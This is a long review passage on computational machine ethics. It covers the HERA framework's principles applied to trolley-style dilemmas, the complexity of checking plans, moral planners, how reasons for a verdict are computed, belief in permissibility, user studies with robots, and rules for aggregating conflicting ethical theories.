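A bad fact is a means to part of the goal if the plan achieves that part but would not achieve it if the bad fact were removed from the effects of some set of the plan's actions.

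The utilitarian principle is demanding because it permits a plan only if the agent could not have brought about a better outcome, regardless of the goal the user set. For example, a robot that makes tea as instructed acts impermissibly if it could also have watered a plant that its owner values.

### The lever and the footbridge

Lindner and colleagues apply the principles to the trolley case and its best-known variant, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a big man off a footbridge onto the track. He dies and the five survive. The utilities of the people's lives and deaths are the same in both models, but pushing has a utility of −1 and pulling the lever has a utility of 0.

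| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Permissible | Forbidden | Permissible |
| Utilitarian | Permissible | Permissible | Forbidden |
| Do-no-harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permissible |
| Asimovian | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | Permissible | Forbidden | Permissible |
| Double effect | Permissible | Forbidden | Forbidden |

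The paper gives the verdicts on acting, and on doing nothing under the utilitarian, do-no-harm and Asimovian principles. The remaining three follow from the definitions if doing nothing has a utility of zero. (Strictly speaking, doing nothing is not a plan in these models, because the goal is to save the five.)

Three principles distinguish pulling the lever from pushing the man. The deontological principle does so only because the modeller gave pushing a negative utility. The do-no-instrumental-harm principle does so because the man's death is a means to saving the five. If the program removes his death from the effects of pushing, he stays on the bridge, the trolley does not stop and the five die. In the lever case, the five still live when the program removes the one death. Double effect forbids pushing the man for both reasons.

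The verdict on instrumental harm depends on the footbridge model giving the man only two possible values, "on the bridge" and "dead on the track". His body, rather than his death, stops the trolley. A modeller could instead use one variable for where he is and another for whether he is alive, and have the trolley kill him when it hits him. Removing his death would then leave his body on the track and the five alive, so the do-no-instrumental-harm principle would permit the push. Double effect would still forbid it, but only because the model assigns −1 to pushing.

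The 2017 HERA paper gave no clear verdict on doing nothing under double effect. The principle now forbids it, because the final state must have positive utility and doing nothing leaves a utility of −4. The drawback of this requirement is that it counts everything in the final state, not just what the agent causes. Suppose a robot carries one person out of a burning house in which two others are already dead. With +1 for a survivor and −1 for a death, the final state has a utility of −1, so double effect forbids the rescue. HERA's formula for single actions would permit it, because it adds up only what the rescue causes.

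### Why causation becomes combinatorial

The order of the steps in a plan is not enough to show whether a fact is a means to a goal. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord proposed a test in 2017 that relies on this order. It classifies one effect as a means to another if some action requires the first effect and a later action produces the second. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel give a counterexample in a 2018 workshop version of their paper. A robot announces that it is teatime, which makes Bob and Alice want tea, and then serves Bob and afterwards Alice. Serving Bob requires that he wants tea, and Alice gets hers later, so the test classifies Bob's desire as a means to Alice's tea, even though Alice would have had her tea if Bob had not wanted any.

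They therefore check what would have happened without the effect, as in HERA's but-for test. But a plan can produce the same effect several times, and it is not obvious which occurrences to remove. Suppose a plan is to switch on a lamp and light a candle to make an object in a room visible. Either one alone illuminates the room. The program has to remove both occurrences of this effect, because removing one at a time would wrongly imply that illuminating the room is not a means to seeing the object.

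Removing every occurrence of an action does not always work either. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, removing both presses leaves the light in the same final state, but removing one changes it. The program therefore has to test every combination of occurrences, and for the do-no-harm principle, every combination of actions.

The number of ways to select actions from a plan doubles with each additional action. *Moral Planning* (Benninger 2018), a student project at Freiburg that built a planner for the do-no-harm principle, gives 4,194,304 selections for a plan of 22 actions.

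Testing selections of actions solves the lamp and candle case but not the overloaded boat. If the man were not thrown overboard, he would still die when the boat sank, and the sinking is not an action in the plan. The do-no-harm principle for plans therefore still permits throwing him overboard. The Asimovian principle also permits it, since no plan saves him.

The do-no-harm principle also gives results that may seem odd when a plan both causes and removes a harm. If a plan removes an existing harm and then brings it back, nobody ends up worse off than at the start, but the principle forbids the plan because skipping only the last step would have left the harm cured. By contrast, a rule Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni proposed in 1994 excuses any harm already present at the start. The do-no-harm principle permits a plan that causes harm and later repairs it. Benninger finds this unintuitive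 and suggests forbidding temporary harm.

The verdict can depend on how the modeller words the actions. Benninger's test cases come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes crates around a board. Suppose an action is written as "move from square A to square B". If the program skips the move before it, the player is no longer at A, so the program skips this move as well. It may then miss a shorter sequence that would have kept a crate off a railway line and prevented a crash, and so permit a plan that the principle should forbid. Wording the action as "move right" solves the problem, but for one small puzzle it increased the time to translate the model for the planner from 0.07 to 32.9 seconds.

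### How the principles depend on each other

The do-no-harm principle permits every plan that the Asimovian principle permits, because if no alternative avoids a harm, no shortened version of the plan avoids it either. The reverse does not hold, because doing nothing always satisfies the do-no-harm principle, even when the agent could have prevented a disaster.

A plan can also do instrumental harm even if it does no harm, as Lindner and colleagues show with an abstract example. In a concrete version, an agent wants a door to open, and the only available action turns on both a lamp and a painfully loud siren. A timer then opens the door if the lamp and the siren are both on or both off, and turns on the siren in any case.

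- If the agent acts, both are on, the door opens and the siren is on at the end.
- If the agent does nothing, both are off when the timer checks them. The door opens, and the timer turns on the siren. The noise is therefore unavoidable, and the do-no-harm principle permits the action.
- If the action turned on the lamp but not the siren, the two would not match and the door would stay shut. The noise is therefore a means to opening the door, and the do-no-instrumental-harm principle forbids the action.

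The example is contrived, and the door would also have opened if the agent had done nothing. But it shows that a harm can be a means within a plan even when the harm would have happened without the plan.

Double effect contains the deontological and do-no-instrumental-harm principles as conditions, so it can never permit a plan that either of them forbids.

Because of these relations, agreement among modules is not independent confirmation of a verdict. Five of the six principles forbid pushing the man, but two of those verdicts follow from others. If the do-no-harm principle forbids the push, the Asimovian principle must forbid it too, and the deontological verdict guarantees the one from double effect. That leaves three separate objections, to the act of pushing, to causing a death and to using that death as a means. The last two both depend on the same −1 for the man's death.

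### The cost of checking a plan

Lindner and colleagues also prove how hard it is to check a given plan under each principle.

| Principle | Cost of a check | What the check has to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Polynomial time | A bad action in the plan |
| Do-no-harm | co-NP-complete | A selection of actions without which some harm would not occur |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm, double effect | co-NP-complete | A selection of harmful effects without which the goal would fail |
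| Utilitarian | PSPACE-complete | Any reachable final state with a higher utility |
| Asimovian | PSPACE-complete | Any alternative that avoids one of the harms |

A program solves a problem in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. In a co-NP problem, every "no" answer has a short proof that can be checked quickly, although finding the proof may take a very long time. PSPACE contains the problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A "complete" problem is among the hardest in its class, and every known method for solving co-NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

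For the do-no-harm principle, a "no" answer means that the plan is impermissible, and the short proof is a set of actions whose omission prevents a harm. The paper shows that finding this set can be hard by translating a standard logic puzzle into a plan. The puzzle is to make a formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. The plan has one action per variable. Performing the action sets the variable to true, and skipping it leaves the variable false. The harm is avoidable exactly if some choice of which actions to perform makes the formula true. A fast check for the do-no-harm principle would therefore solve all such puzzles fast.

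The utilitarian and Asimovian principles are harder to check because the alternatives include plans that share no steps with the one under review. Checking a single plan then becomes as hard as planning itself.

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) concludes from results of this kind that perfect moral machines are impossible. That is true if a perfect machine must give the exact verdict in every case within a reasonable time. But the results are about the worst case, and the trolley plan has only one action to skip. Ordinary planning is also PSPACE-complete, yet robots routinely use planners. The paper treats the results as a guide to trade-offs, since a robot in a classroom has more time to decide than a car in fast traffic.

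Some principles take more computation to check than others, which creates a bias in a multi-theory reasoner. Under a time limit, the deontological module will nearly always finish, while the utilitarian module may not. If the program reports only finished verdicts, or treats a missing verdict as permission, the principles that are quicker to check will have more influence for reasons unrelated to ethics. A separate "undecided" verdict would avoid this. The program can also use the logical relations between principles to save work. For instance, if a plan fails the do-no-harm check, the program doesn't need to run the slower Asimovian check.

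A module could also compare a plan with a short list of alternatives. According to *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022), which ranks plans in a related framework, comparing two given plans takes polynomial time, whereas determining whether any better plan exists is PSPACE-complete. A utilitarian would forbid a plan if the list contained one better alternative. If the list contains none, the plan may still be impermissible, because a better plan may exist outside the list.

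### Generating permissible plans

A planner that only checks finished plans may produce thousands of impermissible ones first. Benninger therefore adjusted a standard search method so that it postpones options involving avoidable harm. In the modified puzzles, the player can crush a cat or leave a crate on the railway line. In one puzzle, an ordinary planner found a five-step solution that killed the cat, while the moral planner's shortest permissible solution had 22 steps. The versions that solved this puzzle took less than a second.

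The last puzzle was the same except for a train crash at the start that the player could not prevent. The two versions that solved it took between 12 and 15 minutes, and the others ran out of time after an hour. Because of the crash, the program had to keep checking whether the player was responsible for harm. It could skip this causal test in most states of the puzzle without the crash, because they contained no harm. Guiding the search helped less than expected. A version that only tested finished plans often did as well or better, because it could reject most bad plans immediately by comparing them with doing nothing.

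Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, build the ethical principle into the planning problem, so any plan an ordinary planner finds is permissible. For deontology, they delete all bad actions. For do-no-harm, they add a marker to each bad fact that records whether one of the agent's actions produced it, and they extend the goal to exclude marked harms. For utilitarianism, the program goes through the possible final states from best to worst until it finds one the planner can reach. If that state does not include the user's goal, the program reports that no permissible plan exists.

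This method avoids testing selections because it uses a simpler definition of cause. An agent causes a bad fact if the fact holds at the end and one of the agent's actions had it as an effect. The model has no timed events, so the modeller has to write the one death into the action of pulling the lever. Sarmiento and co-authors object to this. The definition also ignores whether the harm would have happened anyway, so if drowning is an effect of the throw, the do-no-harm principle now forbids throwing the man out of the boat. Krarup and colleagues leave more complex principles to future work.

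Other systems combine ethical considerations in one plan instead of giving a verdict for each theory. *Generating preferred plans with ethical features* (2021) introduces rules that can express several ethical theories and translates these rules into soft goals, which a planner tries to meet but may give up. In *Principles2Plan*, a language model proposes rules, and the user reviews and ranks them before the planner applies them.

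Some recent agents still decide step by step. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares five agents in a simulated rescue mission. In its example, a user sends the agent to rescue John, and on the way it could pick up Sheila. The utilitarian agent gains 100 points for each person rescued and 50 for each person on board, and loses 100 for each death, with deductions for time and danger. It makes the detour if the state with Sheila on board scores higher than the present one. Because it compares only these two states, it misses any death that the delay causes later, and in the example it reaches John too late. Unlike in the broken window example, the gain comes first and hides a later loss.

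The deontic agent replaces its next action if another would lead to a state that better respects the norms, but leaves the rest of the plan unchanged. It therefore cannot accept one violation now to prevent several later. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues also include a "dutiful" agent, which checks before each detour whether it could still rescue John in time. It goes to John first and then picks up a third victim, Max.

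## How disagreement between theories is reported to people

Lindner and colleagues imagine that a robot whose ethical modules disagree would admit its uncertainty and ask people what they think. In *Embedded ethics*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) imagine a machine that shares control with an operator. It would suggest decisions and give arguments for and against each one from ethical theories that the operator might not have considered.

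The simplest report is a table with a verdict for each principle and action. It shows that the principles disagree, but not why. For example, HERA's table for the care robot shows that only the principle of double effect forbids the lie. It doesn't show that the lie fails just one of that principle's five conditions, or that this condition concerns Mr Smith's false belief.

### When a theory gives no verdict

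Some tables have a third kind of entry besides permission and prohibition, such as HERA's "not applicable". In the formal model by Bonnemains and colleagues, a decision is acceptable, unacceptable or undetermined under each ethical theory. It is undetermined when it cannot be established whether the decision violates the theory's principles.

In practice, only their version of utilitarianism returns the verdict "undetermined". It ranks facts instead of assigning them numbers, and the modeller may leave some facts unranked. One decision beats another if its good results rank higher and its bad results are less bad. The winner is then acceptable and the loser unacceptable. If neither decision wins on both counts, both are undetermined.

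In the test case, a drone must destroy a missile launcher before the launcher can attack an allied ammunition factory. On the way, the drone detects a missile heading for a supply shed near civilians. It can fly into the missile's path, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory under threat. Or it can continue and destroy the launcher, which protects the factory but lets the missile harm the civilians.

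| Theory | Shield the civilians | Destroy the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, lives and goods not ranked | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Utilitarian, lives ranked above goods | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Deontological | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Double effect | Unacceptable | Depends on the test of proportionality |

The utilitarian verdict here is undetermined only until the modeller ranks human lives above goods, so it reflects missing input rather than a hard moral problem. But a verdict can also be undetermined with a complete ranking, if one decision does both more good and more harm than the other. HERA's utilitarian principle would settle such a case by adding up the numbers.

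The deontological theory accepts both decisions because Bonnemains and colleagues assume that both are good in themselves.

The entry "depends" in the last row is a different matter. Double effect requires the harm to be proportionate to the good, and Bonnemains and colleagues offer two ways to test this when there are several harms or benefits:

- Every harm must be proportionate to at least one benefit. Destroying the launcher passes, because they treat harm to the civilians as proportionate to the safety of the factory.
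- For every benefit, at least one harm must be proportionate to it. Destroying the launcher fails, because harm to the civilians is not proportionate to keeping the drone intact.

Each test gives a definite verdict, so the modeller has to choose between them. The second test is hard to defend because adding a benefit can make a permitted act prohibited. Destroying the launcher would be permitted if the factory's safety were the only benefit in the model, but it is prohibited once the drone's survival is added as another benefit.

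Part of the disagreement between the rows may come from the inputs. For the utilitarian verdict, the modellers rank any harm to people as worse than any loss of goods. For double effect, they treat the harm to the civilians as proportionate to the safety of a factory, which by their definition means that the harm matters less than the factory's safety or about as much. The two assumptions are compatible only if the factory matters almost as much as the civilians. Without the second assumption, double effect would forbid destroying the launcher under either test, as utilitarianism does.

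A missing verdict can therefore have several causes, each requiring a different response. HERA's "not applicable" means that an action has no direct consequences to assess. "Undetermined" may be resolved if the user supplies a ranking. If a planner runs out of time, the user can allow it more. If all three cases shared one symbol, the user would not know which response was needed.

### Which conditions fail

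HERA's record of the conditions that an action meets or violates is more informative than a verdict. The robot IMMANUEL turns this record into speech using a database of sentence patterns and movements. In the case of the care robot's lie, IMMANUEL can explain that the principle of double effect forbids lying because this "would mean to utilize a bad means".

Such a record can distinguish verdicts that look the same in a table. In the footbridge case, the double effect rules of Bonnemains and colleagues forbid both pushing the man and doing nothing, but for different reasons. The harm from pushing him is proportionate, but the act is bad in itself and uses his death as a means. Doing nothing fails only the proportionality requirement, because five people die and one survives.

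The record also helps a user judge how serious an objection is. Double effect forbids the drone from shielding the civilians because its own destruction would be the means of saving them. Bonnemains and colleagues doubt this result themselves and ask whether we shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is in danger. An operator who saw only "unacceptable" would not know that the objection was to losing a drone.

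A list of conditions can also reveal differences between versions of a principle. Möllney (2019), in *Berechnung von Gründen unter verschiedenen ethischen Prinzipien*, a bachelor's thesis from the Freiburg group, checks the trolley case against HERA's five conditions for double effect. Refraining fails the third and fifth conditions, as it does on a literal reading of the formula, and is therefore forbidden. The list also shows that she calculated the balance as 1 − 5 = −4. This figure includes everything that is true after the bystander refrains, although she defines the principle as counting only what the action causes.

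### Computing reasons

A person can know that a condition failed without knowing which facts made it fail. Lindner and Möllney therefore wrote a procedure that extracts sufficient and necessary reasons from the formula of a principle. A sufficient reason guarantees the verdict, while without a necessary reason the verdict would have been different.

Möllney illustrates the distinction with a forest fire. If the fire needs both a lightning strike and a dropped match, each is necessary but not sufficient. If either one is enough, each is sufficient but not necessary.

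In logic, a *prime implicant* of a formula is a set of statements that together guarantee that the formula is true, but would not if any one of them were removed. A *prime implicate* is an "or" statement that must be true whenever the formula is true, but would not have to be if any part of it were removed. Lindner and Möllney take sufficient reasons from the prime implicants and necessary reasons from the prime implicates.

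Their example is the trolley case with one person on each track. The trolley is heading for person 1, and pulling the lever would send it towards person 2. The do-no-harm principle permits refraining. After the bystander refrains, person 1 is dead and person 2 is alive, so four statements matter:

- C1: refraining causes the death of person 1.
- B1: the death of person 1 is bad.
- C2: refraining causes the survival of person 2.
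- B2: the survival of person 2 is bad.

The principle permits refraining if the following formula is true:

(¬C1 ∨ ¬B1) ∧ (¬C2 ∨ ¬B2)

Each of the two outcomes either does not result from refraining or is not bad. The procedure then has four steps.

1. A solver finds every combination of true and false statements that satisfies the formula. A second program discards impossible combinations, such as those in which the same event is both good and bad.
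2. The procedure removes everything superfluous from each combination. This leaves four prime implicants, each with one part from each bracket: ¬C1 ∧ ¬C2, ¬C1 ∧ ¬B2, ¬B1 ∧ ¬C2 and ¬B1 ∧ ¬B2. (The paper misprints the last two.)
3. It keeps those that are true in the model. The death of person 1 is bad, so the two that contain ¬B1 drop out. One remaining reason is that refraining causes neither the death nor the survival. The other is that refraining does not cause the death, and the survival is not bad.
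4. For the necessary reasons, it negates the formula, finds the prime implicants of the result and negates those. This gives the two brackets of the original formula. Since the death is bad, the first bracket can only be true if ¬C1 is true, so the procedure shortens it to ¬C1.

The reasons in step 3 contain more than most listeners need, since few people would ask whether person 2's survival is bad. Lindner and Möllney therefore add a third kind of reason, a necessary reason whose parts all occur in one sufficient reason. They adapt the idea from the philosopher J. L. Mackie's account of causes. Only ¬C1 qualifies here, so HERA can output the explanation that refraining is permissible because it does not cause person 1's death.

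### When there are too many reasons

A short reason of this kind does not always exist. If pulling the lever kills both people, the do-no-harm principle forbids pulling it, and either death alone would be enough to forbid it. The prohibition is overdetermined, like a fire that either lightning or a match could have started.

There are now two sufficient reasons for the verdict, one for each death, so neither death is necessary. The necessary reasons are four "or" statements, such as "pulling causes the death of person 1 or it causes the death of person 2". None of them is part of a sufficient reason, so the program has to use one of the longer kinds.

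The "or" statement suggests that the robot does not know who will die, when it knows that both will. A sufficient reason mentions only one of the deaths, so a user who found a way to prevent that death would be surprised that the action was still forbidden. Möllney's analysis shows that an action that causes *n* harms has *n* separate sufficient reasons, and that only the full list joined by "or" is both sufficient and necessary.

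The procedure was also slow. Explaining why refraining is permissible took very little time under do-no-harm, but several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer under double effect. Lindner and Möllney attribute the slowness to the search for all prime implicants, whose number can grow exponentially.

Explanations that draw reasons from principles may have two further limits. A listener who does not know the do-no-harm principle may ask why causing a death is a reason at all. A principle may also give the wrong kind of reason. In an example from the philosopher Michael Stocker, someone visits a friend in hospital. "I am visiting you because visiting is not bad" would be a poor explanation, since the visitor should come because they care about the friend.

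Reasons also depend on how the modeller wrote the equations. In one of Möllney's test cases, terrorists have hijacked an airliner with 100 passengers and threaten to fly it into a building with 500 people inside. The government can shoot it down over a desert. In her model, the passengers die if the government shoots or refrains. If HERA sets *shoot* to false, *refrain* stays false and the passengers live, so shooting causes their deaths and do-no-harm forbids it. *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure* (Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues, 2017) instead gives a similar airliner case the same structure as the overloaded boat. The passengers die if the government shoots or the plane crashes into its target, so shooting does not cause their deaths and do-no-harm permits it. The passengers die in every option in both models, yet HERA would give opposite reasons.

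Reasons are most useful to a user faced with conflicting verdicts because the user can compare them. In the case with one person on each track, the deontological principle permits pulling the lever because pulling is not bad in itself. Do-no-harm forbids it because it causes the death of person 2, and that death is bad. Both reasons are true in the model, so the two principles differ on whether causing a death is enough to make an action wrong, not on the facts of the case. HERA computes the reasons for each principle separately, so the user has to make this comparison.

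### Degrees of belief

All these reports assume that the utility of each consequence (how good or bad it is) is known. Lindner and colleagues drop this assumption with a *doxastic causal agency model* ("doxastic" means "concerning belief"), which consists of several causal agency models and a probability for each. In their paper, the models differ only in their utilities.

The example is again the robot that does not know whether humans value killing or cake. It starts with four models, each with a probability of 0.25, and learns by watching people praise or condemn things. The probability of observing praise for something is 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 otherwise, and the probability of observing condemnation is 0.8 if it is bad and 0.2 otherwise.

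First the robot sees someone praise a cake. It multiplies the probability of each model in which cakes are good by 0.8, which gives 0.20, and the probability of each other model by 0.2, which gives 0.05. The four results add up to 0.5, so it divides each by 0.5 to make the total 1. Then it sees someone condemn a killing and repeats the calculation.

| Model | At the start | After the praise | After the condemnation |
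|---|---|---|---|
| Killing bad, cake bad | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Killing bad, cake good | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Killing good, cake bad | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Killing good, cake good | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

For each principle, the robot then adds up the probabilities of the models in which that principle permits an action. Lindner and colleagues call the sum the "belief in permissibility". For baking the cake, it develops as follows:

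| Principle | Permits baking if | At the start | After the praise | After the condemnation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Killing is bad | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Double effect | Cake is good | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Pareto | Killing is bad or cake is good | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

For killing, the final values are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.36. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the three principles now agree, and all three do give baking the higher value.

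The agreement is weaker than it appears because the two values of 0.80 come from different models. The utilitarian value is the robot's confidence that killing is bad, and the double effect value is its confidence that cake is good. If the robot also saw someone condemn a cake, then by the same calculation the utilitarian value would stay at 0.80, the double effect value would fall to 0.50, and the Pareto value would be 0.90.

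The Pareto principle often permits both options, so its values tend to be high. At the start it gives 0.75 to both baking and killing. The 0.96 therefore doesn't mean that the principle supports baking more strongly than the others do.

The method gives one number for each principle and never weighs the principles against each other. Its probabilities are about what is good, not about whether utilitarianism or double effect is correct. The robot could therefore become almost certain about human values without resolving the disagreement between the principles. For example, if it were sure that killing and cake were both good, it would be almost certain that the utilitarian principle forbids baking and that double effect permits it.

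In the example, the praise for the cake does not change the utilitarian value, because a utilitarian who learns that cake is good still does not know whether killing would be better. Lindner and colleagues therefore expect utilitarians to find the praise less informative than other people do, and they suggest testing this prediction.

### Studies with people

The Freiburg group and its collaborators also ran experiments, most of them on how people see a robot that reasons about ethics.

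Kuhnert and colleagues predicted that people would find a dilemma harder when the utilitarian and Pareto principles disagree about it. Sixty workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, compared three dilemmas in pairs and picked the harder one in each pair, assuming that they should aim to save lives. The principles agree about the overloaded boat but disagree about the trolley and about a pregnant woman whose treatment would save her triplets but kill her.

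| Pair | Which dilemma participants found harder | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy and trolley | 30 each | No difference |
| Pregnancy and boat | Pregnancy 38, boat 22 | Borderline |
| Trolley and boat | Trolley 44, boat 16 | Clear difference |

Kuhnert and colleagues report the second result as significant at the 5 per cent level, but an exact two-sided test on 38 out of 60 gives a p-value of about 0.052, just above the threshold. Participants also rated on a scale from 0 to 100 how much harder their chosen dilemma was, and these ratings showed no significant differences.

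Lindner and colleagues cite this study to defend including the Pareto principle in HERA, but three dilemmas are weak evidence. The boat case was the only one without a disagreement, so anything else peculiar to it could also explain the result. One obvious candidate is that the big man dies whatever the crew does, which may make the choice easier even for people who don't have two theories in mind.

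In the same year, Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen published *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot*, a study in which participants discussed with the robot IMMANUEL whether lying was permissible in a given situation. The robot first signalled that it was uncertain, then disagreed with whatever view the participant held and asked for a justification. The study measured how participants judged the robot, including how moral they thought it was. The design uses IMMANUEL's ability to defend several ethical views, but each participant heard it argue against their own position and did not see several theories' verdicts together. Lindner and colleagues conclude from their work with IMMANUEL that such a robot can help some people become aware of their moral standpoint.

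People may blame a robot more for a moral decision if it admits uncertainty. In a 2018 pilot study, *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot*, Stellmach and Lindner showed 80 people a video of a robot explaining a moral dilemma and its decision. The robot sounded certain in one version and uncertain in the other. Participants who did not already know the dilemma blamed the uncertain robot more for the same decision. The robot's uncertainty had less effect on how wrong they thought the decision was, and no significant effect on their general impression of the robot.

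The full article by Stellmach and Lindner (2019) reports two experiments of this kind and again found that people who were new to the dilemma blamed the uncertain robot more. The second experiment suggests that people blamed the uncertain robot more because they saw it as more humanlike. The finding matters for the proposal that a robot should voice uncertainty when its principles disagree, since most users of a household robot will not have studied moral dilemmas. But the effect appeared only in a subgroup, and the experiments varied how the robot expressed itself, not whether it explained that two ethical theories gave different answers. People might react differently to that explanation.

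Wächter and Lindner (2018), in *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots*, compared how much people blame companion robots across several dilemmas. They suggest that these robots may do best with procedures based on rules or values rather than utilitarian calculation. This suggestion is in tension with the group's claim that developers should not try to pick the right theory, because it uses people's reactions to favour one kind of theory over another. Lindner, Kuhnert and colleagues (2019), in *Perception of Creative Responses to Moral Dilemmas by a Conversational Robot*, studied how people perceive a robot that responds creatively to a dilemma.

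None of these experiments tests the reports that multi-theory reasoners produce. A test would have to show people the verdicts of several theories on the same case and find out whether they understand the disagreement, change their minds or make decisions they can justify better. It could also compare a plain table with a list of failed conditions and with computed reasons. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this either. Lindner and Möllney announced in 2019 that a user study on their three kinds of reasons was under way, but *Felix Lindner Publications*, which lists Lindner's papers up to 2020, contains no study under that description.

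## Turning conflicting verdicts into one decision

A table of verdicts or a list of reasons helps a person who has time to deliberate, but a robot that has to act on its own needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns the verdicts of several modules into one decision. Neither HERA nor the Paris framework includes such a rule.

### Letting the owner choose

One way to avoid conflicts is to let a person pick a single theory before the machine starts. Rautenbach and Keet designed a file format for this purpose and named it Genet, for "general ethical theory". Each file starts from one of four base theories (utilitarianism, egoism, Kantianism or Christian divine command theory). The base theory fixes which kinds of beings count morally. For Kantianism these are only humans, while divine command theory includes other animals and nature. The owner then sets:

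- the agent on whose behalf the machine reasons, which can be a person, a family or a business but not the machine itself;
- any changes to the principles that the base theory allows (a utilitarian may delete some, a divine command theorist may add some, and a Kantian must leave them alone);
- thresholds for how drunk or distressed people may be before the machine gives their requests less weight.

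Rautenbach and Keet work through two household cases. In one, an injured alcoholic called Mia is very drunk and asks her care robot for another drink. In the other, a smart home notices that the family's teenage daughter is smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. It can tell the police, the parents or only the daughter, or it can do nothing.

| Theory in the file | Mia's drink | The marijuana |
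|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Refuse | Tell the police |
| Egoism | Refuse | Tell the parents |
| Kantianism | Serve | Tell the police |
| Divine command theory | Either | Tell the police |

The Kantian robot serves the drink because refusing would put its own aim of healing Mia above her choice.

A single theory does not always decide a case. The Ten Commandments do not mention drunkenness, so under divine command theory the robot does whatever its manufacturer has configured. Principles within one theory can also conflict, for instance when only a lie will save someone's life. Genet then supports reporting the conflict without making a decision, and Rautenbach and Keet leave weighting the principles to future work.

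The wrong person may also choose the settings. In the egoist version of Mia's case, she is 85 per cent drunk and her threshold is 30 per cent, so the robot treats her request as optional and the harm to her health decides the matter. If she had set the threshold at 90 per cent, her request would have kept its weight, and the published argument includes no way to balance it against her health. Rautenbach and Keet give a worse example, a smart home that may call the police about domestic abuse if it reasons for the whole family but may not if it reasons for the abusive husband.

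One recommendation is that designers make it inconvenient to change theories, so that owners do not switch to whichever suits them at the moment. This prevents some abuse, but it doesn't help if the first setting was badly chosen.

### Unanimity, counting and ranking

Other rules keep all the theories and combine their verdicts. In the Paris group's medical case, the decision depends heavily on which rule is used. The next table shows the results of applying three simple rules to the verdicts that Berreby and colleagues published for the treatments Alpha, Beta and Gamma.

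| Rule | Good defined by helpfulness | Good defined by the right to life |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | None | None |
| Unanimity without the killing ban and the Kantian rule | None | Alpha |
| Most approvals | Beta and Gamma tie (3, 4, 4) | Alpha (6, 4, 3) |
| Most approvals without benefits versus costs | Three-way tie (3, 3, 3) | Alpha (5, 3, 2) |
| Least bad consequence ranked first | Alpha | Alpha |
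| Double effect ranked first | Beta | Alpha or Beta |
| Act utilitarianism ranked first | Gamma | Alpha |

Unanimity permits an action only if every module permits it. It requires no weights or scores, but one strict module can block every action, and adding a module can never make more actions permissible. For example, the ban on killing and the Kantian rule each forbid all three treatments. Even with both removed, no treatment is permitted if the doctor values helpfulness, because the least-bad-consequence principle permits only Alpha and act utilitarianism permits only Gamma.

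HERA's three principles from 2017 agree on throwing the switch and on throwing the man overboard. They deadlock in the case of the lying robot, because double effect forbids the lie and the utilitarian principle forbids refraining from it. The robot will still do something, even if it only stands still, so a rule that requires unanimity needs a fallback to decide the hardest cases.

Counting approvals selects the action that the most modules permit. In the helpfulness version, four of the eight modules don't affect the result because each gives all three treatments the same verdict. Of the other four, the least-bad-consequence principle permits Alpha, double effect permits Beta, act utilitarianism permits Gamma, and the benefits-versus-costs principle permits both Beta and Gamma. Double effect already includes the benefits-versus-costs test, so Alpha fails both modules because its total is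 negative. Without the separate benefits-versus-costs module, all three treatments would tie.

A count of this kind depends partly on how many versions of each theory someone programmed. One remedy is to give each theory a *credence*, the probability that it is right, and weight its vote by that credence. A programmer who splits a theory into two variants then divides its credence between them. But the voting method must also give the same result whether or not the theory is split, as *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) shows with a trolley case.

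In Ecoffet and Lehman's example, utilitarianism has a credence of 60 per cent and favours throwing the switch, while deontology has 40 per cent and opposes it. If each theory's credence is its voting budget, and the strength of a vote is the square root of the amount spent, throwing the switch wins by √0.6 ≈ 0.77 to √0.4 ≈ 0.63. But if the designer divides deontology into two versions with 20 per cent each, their combined vote against throwing the switch is 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89, and they win. Ecoffet and Lehman prevent splitting a theory from strengthening its vote by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying the finished votes by the credences.

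Ranking the theories avoids counting. The machine follows the top theory and uses the next one only if the first permits several actions. With helpfulness as the value, the machine could select any of the three treatments, depending on which theory is at the top. If the benefits-versus-costs principle comes first, it leaves Beta and Gamma. Double effect in second place would then select Beta, while act utilitarianism would select Gamma. If the top theory forbids every action, as the Kantian rule does here, the designer has to decide whether the machine should stop or move on to the next theory.

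The drawback of ranking is that a lower theory can never override a higher one, however much is at stake. If double effect ranks first and Gamma uses a death as a means, the doctor must choose Beta even if Gamma would cure all but one of the patients.

### Expected choiceworthiness

Unanimity, counting and ranking use only permissions and prohibitions, so they ignore how strongly a theory favours one action over another. Maximising expected choiceworthiness takes this into account. Choiceworthiness is a number for how good an action is according to a theory. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord developed the approach in their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), and Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, state its components formally. If c(t) is the credence in theory t and t(a) is the choiceworthiness of action a under that theory, the expected choiceworthiness of a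 is

EC(a) = Σ c(t) × t(a), summed over all theories t.

The machine performs the action with the highest result. The method resembles ordinary decision-making under risk, where people multiply the value of each outcome by its probability.

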